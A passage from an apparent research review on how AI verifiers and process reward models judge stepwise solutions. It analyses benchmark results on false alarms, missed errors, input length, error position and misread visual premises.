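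*Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) tested several methods of labelling each statement in a chain of reasoning as true or false, using four small language models on artificial logic problems. The chains required one to five deductions, and the researchers had reversed half of the statements. As chains grew, the share of statements labelled correctly stayed nearly constant, but the share of chains with every label correct fell. Getting every label right is a stricter test than deciding whether to reject a solution, so this result gives little indication of how much a verifier's accuracy would change with length.

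### Step verdicts and whole verdicts in Hard2Verify

Testing the assumption of independence requires verdicts on both individual steps and whole solutions. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides both for 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The solutions contain 1,860 steps in total, about nine each. Mathematical experts spent an average of 90 minutes grading each solution, and reviewers then checked the grades three times. A step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake or relies on an earlier mistake.

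By this standard, 58% of the steps are correct, but the published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions (21%) have no errors. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions had no errors. If steps went wrong independently, only about one solution in 200 would have no errors. The actual share is higher because one mistake usually makes several later steps wrong too, so errors cluster in the same solutions.

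The table shows how five verifiers performed when they had to judge every step. A verifier rejects a solution if it rejects any of the steps. The last column gives the share of faulty solutions in which the first step the verifier rejected was the true first error. All figures are percentages.

| Verifier | Bad steps rejected | Good steps rejected | Faulty solutions rejected | Sound solutions rejected | First error located |
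|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7 | 5.6 | 93.7 | 14.3 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6 | 11.9 | 90.5 | 19.0 | 51.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.7 | 5.5 | 79.7 | 11.9 | 51.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7 | 2.5 | 58.9 | 2.4 | 24.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.1 | 1.8 | 20.3 | 2.4 | 6.3 |

If GPT-5's false alarms were independent, it would reject about 42% of sound nine-step solutions. It rejected only 14% of the sound solutions (6 of 42). Sound solutions may be shorter than average, but they would need to average fewer than three steps to explain the gap. More likely, false alarms cluster. Under the prompt, verifiers had to reject any step that relies on an earlier error, so one step wrongly marked as an error can lead to several more false alarms in the same solution.

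Correct rejections also cluster. The faulty solutions contain about five wrong steps on average. If Claude Sonnet 4 had judged five wrong steps independently, it would have missed all of them in only about 6% of cases, but it accepted 41% of the faulty solutions. This is partly because some solutions have only one or two wrong steps. But a verifier that accepts a false claim also tends to accept whatever follows from it, so a mistake and the wrong steps that follow from it don't give the verifier independent chances to reject the solution.

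For a nine-step solution with one bad step, the formula predicts an informedness of 0.46 for GPT-5. GPT-5 actually scored 0.79 on whole solutions, slightly higher than its 0.73 on single steps. The formula greatly overstates the damage from false alarms in this test, partly because most of the faulty solutions have more than one wrong step and partly because false alarms cluster in the same solutions. False alarms could still build up over fifty or a hundred steps, but more slowly than the formula predicts.

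When judge models correctly reject a whole solution, they often flag the wrong step. GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 faulty solutions, but the first step it flagged was the true first error in only 107. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected 93 and located the first error in 38. Since Claude rarely rejects good steps, it probably missed the first error in most of the other 55 and flagged a later step. This is good enough for filtering out bad solutions, but not for giving a model feedback on where it went wrong.

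GPT-4.1, one of the weakest verifiers, accepts nearly everything, so it has few false alarms to accumulate but misses most errors. Pandit and colleagues also found that the worse a general-purpose verifier performed overall, the closer it came to accepting every step, whether correct or wrong.

PRMs did worse than the critics on sound solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B accepted 89.5% of the correct steps but only 55.6% of the sound solutions, which is closer to what independent false alarms would produce. However, no whole number of solutions out of 42 gives 55.6%, so this PRM's results must come from a different selection of solutions. The comparison with the critics is therefore only approximate.

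### Too lenient or too strict

If missed errors and false alarms come partly from a verifier's strictness, changing it should reduce one and increase the other. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* changed the strictness of Qwen3-8B by altering the model's internal state at the paragraph breaks in its written assessment. The researchers first measured how the model's state just before it correctly rejected a bad step differed, on average, from its state just before it wrongly accepted one. Adding this difference at every break made the model stricter and cut missed errors by up to a third on one part of ProcessBench. A similar adjustment towards leniency cut false alarms by up to 56.5%. However, each adjustment made the other kind of mistake more common when it was applied to every solution.

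A stricter prompt has the same trade-off. On Hard2Verify, it raised the share of first errors that Qwen3-8B located from 12.8% to 18.0% but lowered the share of sound solutions the model accepted from 94.0% to 78.6%. Predicting whether each solution was sound, and then making the judge stricter or more lenient to match, worked better. With FARE-20B, a model trained as a verifier, this raised the share of first errors located from 28.5% to 37.3% and the share of sound solutions accepted from 76.2% to 81.0%. FARE-20B still failed to locate most first errors, so a fixed level of strictness was only part of its problem.

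Two verifiers can fail in opposite ways on the same solutions. The next table compares Qwen3-8B, used as a critic with a basic prompt, with a 7-billion-parameter PRM from *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026). The problems get harder and the solutions get longer from top to bottom.

| ProcessBench set | Critic: first error located | Critic: sound solutions accepted | PRM: first error located | PRM: sound solutions accepted |
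|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 54.6% | 96.4% | 51.2% | 91.7% |
| MATH | 58.4% | 83.0% | 33.4% | 90.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 54.0% | 76.1% | 15.4% | 86.1% |
| Omni-MATH | 53.8% | 73.4% | 11.3% | 84.6% |

The critic locates errors about equally well in all four sets, but it rejects a growing share of sound solutions from GSM8K to Omni-MATH. Having more steps, and so more chances for a false alarm, explains very little of this increase. On GSM8K, where solutions average 5.1 steps, the critic accepted 96.4% of sound solutions, which implies a false alarm rate of about 0.7% per step. At that rate, it would accept about 95% of sound solutions on Omni-MATH, where the average is 7.4 steps, but it accepted only 73.4%. The extra steps therefore account for less than 2 of the 23 percentage points between the two sets. The rest must come from a higher false alarm rate per step, probably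 because the problems are harder.

The PRM's main problem is missed errors, probably because Jia and colleagues trained it only on whether each solution's final answer was right. It therefore had to learn to locate wrong steps without labels for them. Averaging can't be the direct cause, because for this test the PRM flags the first step it scores as wrong and doesn't combine its scores.

Dilution can occur in this kind of training too. If a PRM learns from the average of its step scores, training penalizes every step in a wrong solution equally, including the correct ones. When the researchers used only the highest error probability instead, since one bad step is enough to make a solution faulty, the PRM gave almost every early step an error probability near zero and reacted only at the last step. By then it had read the whole solution, so it could predict the final result without learning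 where the error was.

Their compromise is a weighted average in which steps with a higher predicted error probability count for more. If *p*ₜ is the predicted probability that the solution contains an error by step *t*, its weight is

*w*ₜ = exp(*p*ₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(*p*ⱼ/α)

In the weighted average, a large α gives all steps nearly equal weight, and a very small α gives nearly all the weight to the step with the highest error probability. If one step in a 50-step solution has an error probability of 0.90 and the others 0.05, the plain average is only 0.017 higher than if every step had 0.05. The weighted average is 0.04 higher with α = 1 and 0.50 higher with α = 0.2, so the choice of α largely determines how much one error counts in a long solution.

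In practice, raising α above its smallest value made the PRM worse on grade-school problems but better on the two hardest sets. Jia and colleagues explain that spreading the blame encourages a PRM to flag more steps, which helps when errors are common and hurts when most steps are sound. Better training labels made a larger difference. With a newer base model and solutions labelled by human experts, the same method scored 52.8 on Omni-MATH instead of 19.9 (the harmonic mean of the two rates in the table). The PRM's poor results on longer solutions were therefore not an unavoidable effect of length.

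The rule that one bad step makes a solution faulty fails if the model later corrects its mistake. Taking the minimum or product of the step scores would still penalise the solution for the retracted step. Jia and colleagues propose removing retracted steps and checking only the argument that remains, but they did not test this.

Formal proofs provide a cleaner test of accumulated false alarms, because a program can reliably label long proofs. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had 24 models check 300 proofs in a simple logical language. For the ten best models, accuracy declined only gently up to about 50 lines, and the best stayed above 80% at every length. A verifier with an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging each line would reject 64% of sound 50-line proofs, so the best models must either raise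 far fewer false alarms or have them heavily concentrated in a few proofs. Among the top models, missed errors were more common than false alarms. DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, rejected 291 of the 300 proofs.

Even the strongest models struggled with a harder set of proofs that run to hundreds of lines. A false alarm rate of just 0.1% per line would reject 5% of sound 50-line proofs but 39% of sound 500-line ones, so length alone should cause some decline. The longer proofs also nest assumptions more deeply, and a model checking line 400 may need a fact established on line 12.

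## How input length and the position of an error affect a judge

A longer solution gives a judge more steps to check and more text to read. The extra text might lower accuracy by itself, even if every step is easy. In experiments with padded inputs, this happens to models that solve problems, especially small models from 2024. There is less evidence on judges. Irrelevant text lowers their accuracy slightly in the few direct tests, and the strongest judge in a test from late 2026 shows no clear decline up to about 32,000 tokens of context. The position of an error affects accuracy in some tests, and some judges do better on late errors than on early ones.

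### How a model uses a long input

A language model processes each token by taking a weighted average of the information it holds about the tokens before it. The weights, called attention, depend on a score for each earlier token and always add up to 1. If one relevant token has a score *s* points above each of the other *n* − 1 tokens, its weight is

e^*s* / (e^*s* + *n* − 1)

With a lead of 8 points, the relevant token gets 75% of the attention among 1,000 tokens, 23% among 10,000 and 3% among 100,000. To keep the same share of attention in an input ten times as long, the token would need a lead about 2.3 points larger. Real models usually lose much less attention because they compute many sets of attention weights in parallel and learn to give irrelevant tokens very low scores. But longer inputs still make it harder to keep attention on the relevant token.

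Relevant passages can also lie further apart in a long input. A model trained mostly on short texts has rarely had to connect a question with a fact 30,000 tokens earlier. Research from 2023 found that models used information worst when it was in the middle of the input, an effect called "lost in the middle".

Every model has a context window, the largest input it accepts. A judge can't give a verdict on an input that exceeds its window, as happened with some judges in LongJudgeBench. A long text may also weaken the image's influence on a vision-language judge.

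### Padding a problem without changing it

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of length alone by inserting up to 30,000 irrelevant tokens between the information needed to solve each problem and the question. The tasks were adding three numbers from a list of 50, grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval).

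In a separate test, the models had to recite the information and the question word for word. With MMLU problems padded to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 out of 1,000 perfectly, as many as without padding, but its accuracy in answering the same questions was 24.2% lower. The model could still find the information but was worse at using it.

The first filler was a set of essays, which might have distracted the models. The team then tried blank spaces and, for the two open models, masked the filler so the models could not attend to it. The table shows accuracy in percent without filler and with 30,000 tokens of it.

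| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, masked filler | Mistral-7B, masked filler | GPT-4o, spaces | Gemini 2.0, spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97.0 → 47.0 | 66.0 → 32.0 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 → 66.5 | 64.5 → 49.4 | 87.8 → 80.8 | 83.2 → 89.4 |
| MMLU | 62.8 → 41.7 | 53.8 → 42.0 | 82.4 → 81.4 | 81.9 → 78.0 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 → 7.3 | 34.8 → 26.9 | 68.3 → 65.2 | 86.0 → 84.2 |

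Masking rules out diluted attention as the cause, because the model attends to the same tokens as it does without filler, but the information and the question are still 30,000 tokens apart. Another test removed this distance by putting the spaces first and the question directly after the information, but the model could attend to the spaces. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral, so neither distance nor diluted attention explains all of the loss. Du and colleagues connect the loss with earlier findings that training leaves models less able to handle some positions in the input than others.

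The two larger models in the table lost much less accuracy, and Gemini improved on GSM8K. A Claude model from the same period dropped from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer.

Shortening the input restored much of the accuracy. The team had Mistral recite the relevant information first, then solve the problem in a new prompt, using only that recitation. When the original prompt contained about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this method raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points from the same method on questions about long documents.

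All these models solved problems instead of judging solutions. A judge does similar work, since it must find the facts a step relies on and reason from them. But GPT-4o and Gemini lost little accuracy, which suggests that the results for 7- and 8-billion-parameter models are a poor guide to the strongest judges of 2026.

### Long prompts and long solutions

Adding documents to a judge's prompt makes the input longer but doesn't change the solution's steps, its errors or the number of opportunities for a false alarm. Adding steps to the solution changes all three at once. A test that lengthens prompts with documents can therefore show how well a judge handles more text, but not how well it checks a long solution.

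*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reports the most direct test of this kind for a judge. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for errors in answers that another system had based on retrieved passages. It found 92.3% of the errors when given only the right passages. When the researchers mixed those passages with 2, 5 or 10 irrelevant documents, that rate fell by 2 to 5 percentage points.

The content of the passages affected the judge's accuracy much more than their length did. When the judge was given the wrong passages, which came from the same kind of task and were as long as the right ones, it found only 76.1% of the errors, and its false alarms rose from 7.5 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

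The researchers also shortened the source to the three sentences nearest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text. The judge found 90.8% of the errors with the shortened source, compared with 92.7% with the full source. False alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. If the length of the full source had been a serious obstacle, the judge should have improved with the shortened one.

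On summaries of long documents, giving the judge the document raised its balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. The researchers suggest that the judge can't use a source that long. But giving it selected evidence instead of the whole document didn't help either (0.680 against 0.692). Either the selection missed the passages the judge needed, or length was not the main problem.

In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), adding completely irrelevant information to user requests also hardly changed the F1 scores of most judges assessing the requests' safety. Deciding whether a request is dangerous usually takes less searching and reasoning than checking a proof, so this result may not apply to verifiers.

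A judge can also go wrong after it has found the right passage. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without. The most common failure was to report an error in both notes. In these pairs, the models usually cited the sentence with the real error when they assessed the faulty note (on average 70% of the time in one test set, versus 12.6% for a random pick), but they could not tell that sentence from the sound version. The notes average only about eight sentences, so long input is very unlikely to be the cause.

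### Long contexts in LongRewardBench

LongRewardBench tests judges on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, but the length comes from the context, such as a document the question is about, not from the answers being compared. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *LongRM*, built it from existing collections of questions about long texts. They had several models answer each question and used an automatic measure suited to the task, such as word overlap with a reference for summaries, to label the better answer. A judge that disagrees with the label may therefore sometimes be right.

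Many judges scored far below the 50% that guessing would give. Llama-3.3-70B chose correctly in 74.9% of pairs at 4,000 tokens, 32.8% at 32,000 and 36.5% at 128,000. Gemma-2-27B fell from 44.0% at 4,000 tokens to zero at 16,000 and above, probably because its context window holds only about 8,000 tokens. A judge that misunderstood a long document would still choose correctly about half the time, so scores well below that suggest these judges often gave no usable verdict. Tang and colleagues report that judges with long inputs frequently failed to follow the required format. Other judges gave explanations that contradicted their verdicts.

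At the greatest length, 128,000 tokens, two judges did better than at 4,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 57.9% to 80.9%, and Qwen2.5-72B's rose from 61.4% to 80.8%. The extra text is unlikely to have made the task easier. The questions at 128,000 tokens may be easier, or the better answer may be more obvious, so the other judges' scores don't isolate the effect of length either.

Training removed much of the decline. The team had a strong model judge short contexts, padded those contexts to full length, and trained Qwen3-8B on the resulting examples. They then trained it on consistent explanations. Accuracy rose from 23.4% to 53.3% at 32,000 tokens and from 25.2% to 87.0% at 128,000. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore judge more accurately at these lengths than Qwen3-8B did before this training, although 53.3% is still close to guessing.

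In a test from November 2026, *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) compared much newer judges: four general-purpose models and 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. He sampled 243 pairs from LongRewardBench with contexts of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The table shows the percent accuracy of eight judges on the 216 pairs that fit in the context window of the decision model Kev-4B. Missing verdicts count as wrong, and the number of pairs in each group is in brackets.

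| Judge | 4K (59) | 8K (59) | 16K (48) | 32K (41) | 64K (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 84.7 | 84.7 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 66.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 | 55.6 |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 78.0 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 61.0 | 77.8 |
| DReX-Max (decision model) | 79.7 | 66.1 | 56.2 | 61.0 | 88.9 |
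| Kev-4B (decision model) | 78.0 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 44.4 |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 76.3 | 66.1 | 39.6 | 19.5 | 0.0 |

The last column has only nine pairs, so it provides almost no evidence. GPT-5.6 without reasoning got eight of them right, with a 95% interval of 57% to 98%. The other columns are imprecise too. From 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the same judge's accuracy fell by 2.6 points, with a margin of error of about 15, so it was roughly level, though a moderate decline is possible. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell by 6.5 points, also well within the margin of error.

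Kev-4B's loss of 22 points over the same range is larger than its margin of about 19. All 14 decision models scored lower at 32,000 tokens than at 4,000, though d1-ultra's score collapsed because its window is only 32,000 tokens. Across all lengths, d1-ultra was right on 73.8% of the pairs it answered. The agreement among decision models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all judged the same few pairs. GPT-5.6's score hardly changed on those pairs, so they can't have been much harder for every judge, but they may have been for weak ones.

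These results suggest that a strong judge in late 2026 can handle a context of tens of thousands of tokens, while smaller judges lose accuracy. They provide little evidence about judging long solutions, because the judge compares two answers and can often choose between them using one passage from the context.

### Early and late errors

Two tests from 2025 report accuracy by the position of the error, and neither finds that, for single steps, errors near the end of a solution are harder to catch. They should be harder to catch if reading more text makes a judge less accurate, at least for a PRM that reads only the steps so far.

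*MPBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 vision-language models on 9,745 items about images, mostly in science and everyday knowledge. GPT-4o had planted errors in correct solutions, most often at step 4. In one task, the judge scored every step of a solution. Its F1 score depended little on where the error was, and for some models it was higher when the error came later. In another task, the judge saw only the steps so far and had to choose the right next step from two candidates. Scores on this task tended to fall as the choice moved from step 2 towards step 10.

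Xu and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate or that the number of possible paths grows too fast. The second explanation doesn't fit the task well, since the judge always has just two candidates. The judge also has more information when it scores the steps of a finished solution, because it sees the correct final answer and the later steps, which may contradict a planted error. It has neither when it chooses the next step. Its performance on finished solutions may therefore stay level because of this extra information, even if late steps are harder to check than early ones.

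Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBENCH*, a text-only benchmark, by having GPT-4o insert errors into correct mathematical solutions. Its 6,216 problems average 13.4 steps. Proprietary general-purpose models caught about the same share of faulty steps at every position. Some PRMs, including Math-Shepherd-7B and ReasonEval-7B, caught a larger share at later positions.

A PRM has more context at step 10 than at step 2, which may make contradictions easier to detect. It may also just flag late steps more often, whether or not they are wrong. Errors become more common as solutions go on in some collections, such as VisualProcessBench, and a PRM trained on similar data could learn this pattern. Only the false alarm rate at each position could show which explanation is right. The improvement also starts from a low level, since ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of the correct steps in the test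 but caught only 21.2% of the faulty ones.

In both tests, an error's position is correlated with the solution's length. An error at step 10 can occur only in a solution with at least ten steps, and solutions with more steps tend to answer harder problems. Late errors also have fewer steps after them. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* points out that when a judge reads the whole solution, both earlier errors and later steps can affect its verdict on a step. Checking each step against only the steps before it removes the influence of later steps but not that of earlier errors.

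An early mistake by the judge can cause many more. In an example from *When the Chain Breaks*, a solution relied on the true statement that any sum of consecutive integers is the difference of two triangular numbers. The checking system looked this up, found a related but different claim, and marked the statement false. It then flagged a run of 18 steps that depended on the statement. If the system had made the same mistake when checking the last step, it would have produced one false flag.

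### Separating the amount of text from the number of steps

Comparing short solutions with long ones can't separate these two causes, because long solutions usually have both more tokens and more steps. An experiment would need at least three versions of the same problem, with the same error and the same judge:

| Version | Steps | Tokens in the solution | Irrelevant tokens outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
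| Short | 10 | 500 | 0 |
| Short with filler | 10 | 500 | 4,500 |
| Long | 100 | 5,000 | 0 |

If the amount of text causes the drop in accuracy, the judge should do about as badly on the second version as on the third. If the number of steps causes it, the second version should be as easy as the first. A result in between would suggest that both contribute. Each version also needs an error-free counterpart to measure false alarms. Placing the filler before the solution in half the cases and after it in the rest would show whether distance from the question matters.

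A fourth version, with ten wordy steps totaling 5,000 tokens, would test whether extra text lowers accuracy more when it is inside the solution than when it is outside. The judge can't safely ignore wordy steps the way it can ignore filler, because any sentence in them might contain the error.

No published experiment on judges appears to have varied tokens and steps separately in this way. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* comes closest to comparing the first two versions, because it adds irrelevant documents around the source while keeping the answers and their errors the same. It doesn't include anything like the third version, and its judge checks claims against a text instead of following a long argument. LongRewardBench uses different questions at different lengths, while MPBench and PRMBench vary the position of the error without padding the input.

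GPT-4o's balanced accuracy is almost 19 points lower on DeltaBench than on PRM800K, a much larger drop than the 2 to 5 points lost with irrelevant documents. If verifiers also lose about 2 to 5 points from extra text, most of GPT-4o's drop must have other causes.

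## Why judges fail to check each step against its evidence

Extra text seems to explain only a few points of the accuracy that judges lose on long solutions. Another possible cause is weak step-level grounding, in which a judge fails to check a step against the evidence for it, such as the image or the earlier steps. Several studies from 2026 found that judges often approve a step because the text around it is detailed or fluent, without checking that evidence. Few of these studies varied solution length, so they better explain how a judge can miss an error than why it might miss more errors in longer solutions.

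### One misread bar

To check a step, a judge has to find its claim, find the evidence for that claim and compare the two. Suppose a bar chart shows that a shop sold 80 units in February and 120 in April. A model is asked by what percentage sales rose between the two months, and it misreads the February bar as 60.

| Step | Evidence needed | Judged from the text alone | Judged with the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
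| 1. February sales were 60. | chart | plausible | wrong, the bar shows 80 |
| 2. April sales were 120. | chart | plausible | correct |
| 3. The rise was 120 − 60 = 60. | steps 1 and 2 | valid | follows from step 1, but the rise was 40 |
| 4. As a percentage, 60 / 60 = 100%. | steps 1 and 3 | valid | follows from step 1, but the answer is 50% |
| 5. Check: doubling 60 gives 120. | steps 1, 2 and 4 | valid | the arithmetic is right, but February sales were not 60 |

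Every step after the wrong visual premise looks valid to a judge that reads only the text, as with the misread tick marks in the triangle problem. Step 5 even looks like independent confirmation.

A judge that does use the chart may still overlook the claim, because many solutions skip step 1 and go straight to "(120 − 60) / 60". It may also look at the wrong bar or misjudge the height of the right one. Even if it correctly reads the bar as 80, it may approve the solution because the solution's numbers are consistent with each other.

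A wrong value may be harder to notice than a missing one because the reader can keep calculating with it. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) deleted or changed one intermediate value in worked solutions and had a small model, Gemma-4-E2B, complete them. When the value came late in the solution, the model reached the right answer in 97.9% of cases if the value was missing but in only 34.5% if it was wrong. It pointed out the wrong value only about a third of the time. The model was solving problems, not judging solutions, but a judge that follows a calculation based on a value misread from a bar chart could easily make the same mistake.

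### Checking visual premises separately

Wang and colleagues report in *Grounding the Score* that misreading the image is the most common type of step error in VisualProcessBench. In one of their examples, VisualPRM gives a high score to a fluent step about a "cylindrical hole" that isn't in the figure. A low score from a process reward model may mean that the step's reasoning is bad or that the model itself misread the image.

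Their method, Explicit Visual Premise Verification (EVPV), tries to separate these two problems. The model that writes the solution also writes a checklist, stating for each step which claim about the image it relies on, if any. A second model, which does not see the solution, extracts a list of facts from the image, such as lengths, table entries and which lines are parallel. EVPV then gives each claim on the checklist a support score *p* between 0 and 1, depending on how well the extracted facts support it. For *M* claims, the reliability of the solution's visual premises is

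*r* = exp((1/*M*) Σⱼ log(ε + *p*ⱼ))

where ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm defined when a claim has no support. A verifier scores each step from −1 to 1, and EVPV multiplies the scores of the steps that rely on the image by a weight

α(*r*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*r* − τ)))

The weight is one half when the reliability equals the constant τ, and β sets how sharply the weight changes around that point. Steps that don't rely on the image keep their original scores.

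In the chart example, the checklist has two claims, "February is 60" with no support and "April is 120" with full support. If ε is 0.01, *r* is about 0.10. With τ = 0.5 and β = 10, the weight is about 0.02, so the scores for steps 1 and 2 fall from 0.9 to almost zero. Steps 3 to 5 keep their scores. EVPV rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and takes their geometric mean, which falls from 0.95 to about 0.74. A solution that read both bars correctly would now beat this one in a best-of-N comparison.

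Adding EVPV raised the macro-F1 of all six general-purpose judges that Wang and colleagues tested on VisualProcessBench. The gains ranged from 0.7 points for GPT-4o-mini to 6.9 for Qwen3-VL-235B, which went from 58.5 to 65.5. They may come from the list of extracted facts that the judges received, which could change their verdicts directly. The weight that multiplies each step's score is unlikely to be the reason. The judges score each step as +1 or −1, and multiplying by a positive weight can't change the sign, so it can't reverse a verdict.

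Tests with the team's own verifier, EVPV-PRM, also suggest that the facts matter. Its macro-F1 dropped from 67.5 to 62.1 without them and to 63.4 when an ordinary caption replaced them. Shuffling the facts so that values and objects no longer matched lowered it to 59.8, which is worse than having no facts. The verifier also relied on the image, scoring only 54.9 with the facts alone.

The weight can affect best-of-N selection, where the size of a score matters as well as its sign. When the verifier chose among eight solutions written by the largest of three InternVL2.5 models, average accuracy on six tests was 55.2% with EVPV-PRM and 50.7% with VisualPRM. For the smallest model, the averages were almost equal (41.7% and 41.4%), and EVPV-PRM did worse on MathVerse-VO (29.5% against 35.8%), where one might expect careful reading of the image to help. The verifiers were also trained differently,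 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking visual premises.

EVPV depends on the solver to list its own premises, and a solver that doesn't identify a step as relying on the image will leave that premise out. The method also fails if the extractor makes the same mistake as the solver. If both read the February bar as 60, *r* will be high and the wrong solution will keep its full score.

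### How well current models read images

Leading models still misread images that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the mugs without steam in a photograph. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Across all the models, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the prompts include an image. More reasoning time helped much less with these errors than with errors on text.

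Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed and that most people could solve, so the prompts are not a representative sample of visual tasks. People working alone got 90.8% of the original prompts right, so the best models beat a single person on average. But the models' errors seem to be concentrated on particular prompts. Kelly and colleagues grouped the prompts into families of four similar ones and estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly four times each. If its errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy would get all sixteen answers right about 61% of the time, but the five best models averaged 85.8%. A judge that looks at the same figure again may therefore just repeat the misreading.

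Using a different model as the judge may not help either, because models tend to find the same images hard. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found that eight models all failed the same 16% of its 2,876 items in each of three runs, including 62% of the counting items. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), when at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, such as missing a decisive visual cue. Models that fail for the same reason may still give different wrong answers, but a judge that misreads an image the same way the solver did will approve the error.

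All three benchmarks test models on answering questions, not judging solutions, so they only indicate how often a judge might misread its evidence. They also don't explain why a longer solution would be harder to judge, because the February bar is equally hard to read whether the solution has five steps or fifty.

### Attention to the image

Long solutions could make judges rely less on the image if their attention to it fades as the text grows. This concern motivated MJ1, a vision-language judge that Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) trained to compare two responses. They did not measure the fading themselves, but they cite earlier studies in which models attended less to an image as they wrote more text. In another cited study, models writing long captions described objects that weren't in the image, but correctly denied seeing them when asked directly. Some of the other citations are about a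 different effect, in which image information matters less in the later layers of a network. This can happen with short text too.

MJ1 first describes the images, then lists the claims in each response, compares them with its descriptions, and evaluates and scores the responses. Kumar and colleagues first tried this procedure by prompting Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, without further training, on 500 comparisons from each of two parts of the MMRB2 benchmark. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 66.2% on edited images and from 53.4% to 55.1% on reasoning about images. The second gain is small enough to be due to chance. The larger gain may come from describing the images early, as Kumar and colleagues suggest, or from checking claims one at a time, which would help even if attention never faded.

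The team then gave the untrained model the wrong images or a blank grey square, and its accuracy fell close to chance. So this judge used the images, at least with this prompt and these tasks. After training, MJ1 reached 77.0% on the whole benchmark and beat Gemini 3 Pro. That figure reflects both the procedure and the training, which also rewarded the judge for keeping its preference when the two responses swapped places.

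None of these experiments tested for fading attention, which would require varying the amount of text between the image and the verdict. One could add correct steps before the misread bar and compare how often the judge catches the error, or show the image again just before the verdict. If showing the image again helped more with long solutions than with short ones, fading attention would be a likely cause.

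### Noticing an error without finding it

Judges also ground their checks poorly in text-only solutions, where the evidence for a step is in the steps before it. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) used 450 mathematical solutions, with a median length of 13 steps, in which people had marked every step correct. A model then rewrote one step near the middle of each solution so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed from the earlier steps.

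Judges had two tasks. In one, they saw the solution up to a particular step and decided whether that step followed. In the other, they saw the whole solution and named the faulty step or reported that there was none. Mittal and Arike also ran both tasks on the original solutions to measure false alarms.

| Judge | One step: catch rate | One step: false alarm rate | Whole solution: catch rate | Whole solution: false alarm rate | Exact step found |
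|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

When the judges were given the whole solution, they reported an error in about nine out of ten faulty solutions but named the right step in only 56% to 68%. They also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the sound solutions, so some of their correct rejections were probably lucky. Informedness, the share of faulty items flagged minus the share of sound items flagged, fell from 0.71 on single steps to 0.34 on whole solutions for GPT-4.1, and from 0.82 to 0.54 for o4-mini.

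The judges were therefore much better at checking a step when they knew which one to check. Part of the drop occurs because false alarms add up over many steps, although GPT-4.1 rejected 55% of sound solutions, fewer than the about 79% expected at 13 steps if false alarms were independent. Judges also tended to name a step slightly before the faulty one, perhaps because they stopped at the first step that looked suspicious.

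Mittal and Arike left the steps after the planted error unchanged, so the catch rates on whole solutions are probably higher than they would be for natural errors, which usually carry through to later steps.

In the single-step task, o4-mini was more likely to miss an error when the altered step had few mathematical symbols and was written mostly in words. When it approved such steps, it tended to explain only in general terms that the step was a valid next one. A judge can compare a number or an equation directly with earlier steps, but it can accept a verbal claim because the claim sounds reasonable.

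### Gaps that judges don't notice

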